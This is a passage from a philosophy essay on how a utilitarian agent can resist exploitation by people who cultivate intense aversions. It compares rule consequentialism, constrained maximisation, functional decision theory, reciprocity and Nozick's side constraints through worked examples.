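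It is less clear that this helps an agent without human weaknesses, such as Hare's archangel. Ben can exploit an archangel as easily as he can exploit a busy manager, since he only needs it to respond to his pain. Hare's reason for having principles, that people make mistakes without them, doesn't apply to an archangel. But Hare also says that a utilitarian can justify self-education by its consequences. So an archangel that saw people acquiring aversions would have a reason to train itself to stop thinking like an archangel about their claims.

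Hare admits that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were intense enough to outweigh all their suffering, his theory would imply that someone ought to satisfy it. He answers that nobody is likely to meet a fanatic of such "heroic stature", and that people should choose everyday principles for the cases they will actually face. However, the number of fanatics may depend on which principles people choose. If an agent gives way to every sufficiently intense desire, more people will come to have intense desires. Hare can take this into account, because he judges a principle by what happens when a society accepts it, but then he can't assume in advance that extreme feelings will stay rare.

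### Following a rule when breaking it would do more good

Rule consequentialism judges acts by whether they follow the rules that have the best consequences. George Berkeley gave an early version in 1712, writing that "our practice must be always shaped immediately by the rule", although the rule itself is meant to promote the good of mankind (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Rule Consequentialism*).

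In his essay in Sen and Williams's collection, Harsanyi explains what utilitarians gain by committing to a shared rule when many of them act at once. Suppose 1,000 voters support a measure and 800 oppose it, and voting is a slight nuisance. An act utilitarian supporter takes everyone else's behaviour as given, so she votes only if she expects exactly 800 other supporters to vote. Most supporters stay at home and the measure fails. Rule utilitarians choose one strategy for all of them, so they all vote and the measure passes.

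Managers who deal with acquired aversions need to coordinate in the same way. Suppose there are 100 of them, and Ben doesn't know which one will handle his complaint. To deter him, at least 11 must always refuse. A manager who refuses deters nobody and only hurts innocent people, unless exactly ten others will refuse. Act utilitarian managers may therefore all yield, even though each would prefer that they all refused 11% of claims. Regan tried to resolve this conflict between judging single acts and judging patterns of behaviour in *Utilitarianism and co-operation*. On his view, people willing to cooperate should identify one another and do whatever is best together, given how everyone else behaves. If 30 of the managers were willing, they could deter Ben by each refusing 37% of claims.

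Harsanyi thinks the greatest advantage of rule utilitarianism is its effect on expectations and incentives. His main example is keeping promises. An act utilitarian breaks a promise whenever breaking it would do even slightly more good than keeping it, and one broken promise barely affects people's trust. But if everyone knows that utilitarians decide this way, people stop relying on their promises. A rule utilitarian instead asks which exceptions to keeping promises would be best if everyone knew about them. Harsanyi assumes that people will know, because anyone, including Ben, can in principle work out which rule is best.

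This also answers the charge that act and rule utilitarianism are equivalent. Richard Brandt and David Lyons argued that if breaking a rule does more good in some case, a better rule would include an exception for it, until the best rule recommends the same acts as act utilitarianism. Harsanyi (1977), in *Rule utilitarianism and decision theory*, replies that this argument leaves out expectations and incentives. Suppose the agent adds the exception "unless yielding would raise the total" to its 11% rule. The exception would improve each decision taken by itself, but everyone would then acquire the aversion, and with half of claimants innocent, the average total would fall from 1.17 to 0.

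The act utilitarian J. J. C. Smart raised a more difficult objection, which he repeats in Smart and Williams's *Utilitarianism For and Against*. He calls obeying a generally useful rule "rule worship" when breaking it would do more good. He can grant that it was useful for people to expect refusals, but the innocent claimant is now in the office, and breaking the rule would spare her 10 at a loss of 4 to Ann. The agent may also be able to break it secretly. Card (2007) presses the objection in *Inconsistency and the Theoretical Commitments of Hooker's Rule-Consequentialism*, arguing that rule-consequentialism either collapses into act consequentialism or contradicts itself. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* cites Eric Wiland's similar complaint that it is "rather arbitrary" to choose rules for the good they do and then ignore how much good each act does, but adds that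 hardly anyone has stated the objection precisely enough.

Brad Hooker replies that a rule consequentialist needn't be committed to producing as much good as possible. She may accept the theory because it fits and explains her moral convictions better than its rivals do. This removes the contradiction, but it doesn't help the strict agent, which does have that commitment.

Hooker also wants the rules to include a duty to prevent disasters, even if this means breaking another rule. This makes rule worship less alarming, but Ben could exploit a badly designed exception. If the agent always gave way to aversions above 1,000, he would acquire one of 1,001. An agent that refuses at a rate of slightly more than 1/*a* also rarely refuses the worst sufferers, but no aversion is strong enough to guarantee that it gives way.

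### Constrained maximisation

David Gauthier argues that it can be rational not to maximise. Eggleston (2017), in *Decision Theory*, groups Gauthier's work with Edward McClennen's as an attempt to derive morality from rationality. Gauthier mostly writes about people pursuing their own aims, but the same reasoning applies to an agent whose only aim is the greatest total utility.

MacIntosh (1992), in *Preference-Revision and the Paradoxes of Instrumental Rationality*, illustrates Gauthier's view with a nuclear example. A superpower that wants to minimize harm faces an enemy that will attack unless the superpower really intends to retaliate. If the attack comes, however, retaliating will only kill more people. Gauthier thinks forming the intention is rational because it reduces expected harm, and that carrying it out is then rational too. On his view, an act is rational if it expresses a disposition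 that it was best to adopt. By this reasoning, if an agent was right to adopt a disposition to refuse 11% of claims, it acts rationally each time it refuses one.

Mark Vorobej reasons in the opposite direction. He argues that after the attack, the best intention to have would be not to retaliate, so retaliating is irrational. A rational agent can't intend to do something irrational, so a rational agent who hates harm can't deter anyone by intending to retaliate. Gauthier would reply that an intention should be judged by whether it was best to form it at the time, not by whether it would be best to form it after the attack. Neither can refute the other without assuming his own view of when to judge an intention.

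MacIntosh avoids the dispute by having the agent change what it wants. Before any attack, the agent has good reason to make itself prefer retaliating to minimising harm if attacked. Retaliation then satisfies the preferences it has at the time, so retaliating is rational in the ordinary sense. The agent keeps its new preference when deterrence fails, because it now wants retaliation for its own sake. A utilitarian could similarly come to value refusing certain claims. Ben does much the same when he acquires an aversion to serve his original wish for quiet.

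MacIntosh adds that retaliating serves no purpose if the enemy was always going to attack, so the agent should adopt a preference for retaliating only against attackers whom its readiness to retaliate could have deterred. In the offices, the agent would always yield to innocent people and always refuse the others. Nobody would acquire an aversion, so the agent would never have to refuse anyone, and the average total would be 3(1 − q). With half the claimants innocent, that is 1.5, compared with 1.17 for the lottery. But this works only if the agent can tell the two groups apart.

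### Choosing policies instead of acts

Some decision theorists would have the agent always choose among policies, so that it never needs to commit itself in advance. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates this with a case of blackmail. A wealthy trading program faces a researcher who has its source code and can predict its behaviour perfectly. He can release a virus that will cost each of them at least $150 million unless the program pays him $100 million within a day. He is very cautious and releases the virus only if he is confident of being paid.

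Under causal decision theory, an agent should pick the act with the best effects. Once the virus is out, paying loses less than refusing, so a program that follows this theory pays. The researcher releases the virus because he foresees this, and he would not have released it if the program were the kind that refuses.

The paper recommends choosing a policy that specifies what to do after each possible observation, and then sticking to it. It credits Gauthier with advocating this in 1994 and Wei Dai with building it into a decision theory in 2009. An agent that chooses this way compares averages of 0, 3 − 9q and 3 − 3.66q, picks the lottery if *q* is below about 0.82, and carries out the refusals.

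Under functional decision theory, a later proposal, an agent treats its choice as the output of a procedure that other people may be predicting. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) gives the example of a traveller stranded in the desert. A driver will take her to town only if he believes she will pay him on arrival. A causal decision theorist would need to make a binding promise, because she knows she won't want to pay once she is in town. A functional decision theorist would pay without one, so a driver who can predict this gives her the lift. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) says that such an agent should refuse a blackmailer even after receiving his letter, and adds that some readers will probably resist this conclusion.

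Choosing a policy gives the agent a consistent reason to refuse, but refusing is harder in the offices than in the blackmail story. If the researcher predicts perfectly, a program that refuses never suffers the virus. The utilitarian agent, however well people predict it, still meets innocent people, and they bear all the pain its refusals cause.

*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* also describes a game that such an agent can lose to a stubborn opponent. A human and a program each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human has heard that the program predicts people well, so he writes 9. The program predicts this and writes 1. People could similarly gain by acquiring aversions regardless of the agent's policy. The lottery wouldn't deter them, so they would count as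 part of *q*. If families brought up enough children this way to raise *q* above 0.82, the agent would do best to yield to everyone.

A causal decision theorist could instead rewrite itself in advance, but this would protect it only against predictions that the rewrite could still affect. If Ben studied the agent's original design last year and concluded that it would always yield, nothing it does today can change what he read, so it would see no benefit in refusing him. Dai's theory is meant to handle this case by treating Ben's prediction and the agent's choice as results of the same procedure. However, in 2015 nobody had a fully satisfactory account of how to reason about what would happen if a procedure gave a different result.

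### Doing for others what they do for you

A participant in the salmon debate thought the mistake was having an ethical system that anyone could exploit. He said he made sacrifices for other people only to the extent that they did the same for him. Someone who exaggerated how much his humming hurt them might get him to stop, but he would then give less weight to their other wishes, so the exaggeration would backfire.

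Suppose Ann stops humming and expects Ben to give up 4 in return by taking over some of her dull tasks. He then has the same incentives as under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, except that he does favours instead of paying money. The arrangement deters him while he minds the humming at only 1, but not once he has an aversion of 10.

Reciprocity doesn't discourage people who want nothing else from Ann. Another participant compared them to a country with secure borders, which loses the benefits of trade but may be content without them. If a group mainly wants to avoid other people's ideas and criticism, it may not mind losing outsiders' favours.

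As with payments, the more serious problem concerns people who have nothing to offer. A patient with advanced dementia may never be able to do anything for Ann. People living two centuries from now can't repay anyone alive today for leaving them a habitable planet. If Ann helps only those who help her, she owes these people nothing.

She could extend the rule to anyone who would return the favour if they could. This covers a patient who was considerate before becoming ill, but not an animal that doesn't understand favours. Or she could demand reciprocity only from those capable of it, but then people would gain by appearing helpless. Either way, she would still give less weight to the pain of someone who could return favours but doesn't. A utilitarian can do this to change behaviour, but she can't hold that the person's pain matters less.

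### Refusing whatever the total

Nozick would refuse for a different reason. His side constraints limit what anyone may do to a person in pursuit of any goal, including protecting rights. They forbid violating one person's rights to prevent five other violations, whereas an agent that aimed only to minimise rights violations might do so.

If Ann has a right to hum, Nozick's agent may not silence her, whether Ben's aversion is 10 or 10 million and whether or not he was born with it. Ben therefore gains nothing by exaggerating, acquiring an aversion, making threats or creating beings who suffer. The average total is 3 − 9q, the same as for an agent that always refuses, but Nozick's agent would still refuse even if every claimant were innocent.

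*The Limits of Utilitarianism* asks whether a theory that judges everything by the good it produces can recognise rights as constraints, or whether rights might themselves rest on a commitment to promote the good. Harsanyi argues that they do rest on this commitment. His rule utilitarian respects rights even when violating them would immediately increase the total good, because people can plan their lives around stable rights. He allows rare exceptions, and he would change the rights if a different set had better effects.

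People can waive the rights Nozick describes. If Ben was born with an aversion of 10, he could offer Ann a favour in exchange for her not humming. If the favour lowered his utility by 5 and raised hers by 5, both would be better off. With an aversion of 1, he wouldn't make the offer. But if he has nothing Ann wants, he has to endure the noise.

Constraints also can't protect Ann until someone decides what her rights are. If Ben has a right to quiet instead, he gets silence with an aversion of only 1, and the total is 0 even though nobody has exploited the agent. Nozick would probably ask who owns the office and what Ann and Ben agreed to when they took their jobs. He also left open whether we may violate side constraints to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". If we may, Ben could still get silence by acquiring a terrible enough aversion, or by creating enough minds that would suffer from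 the humming.
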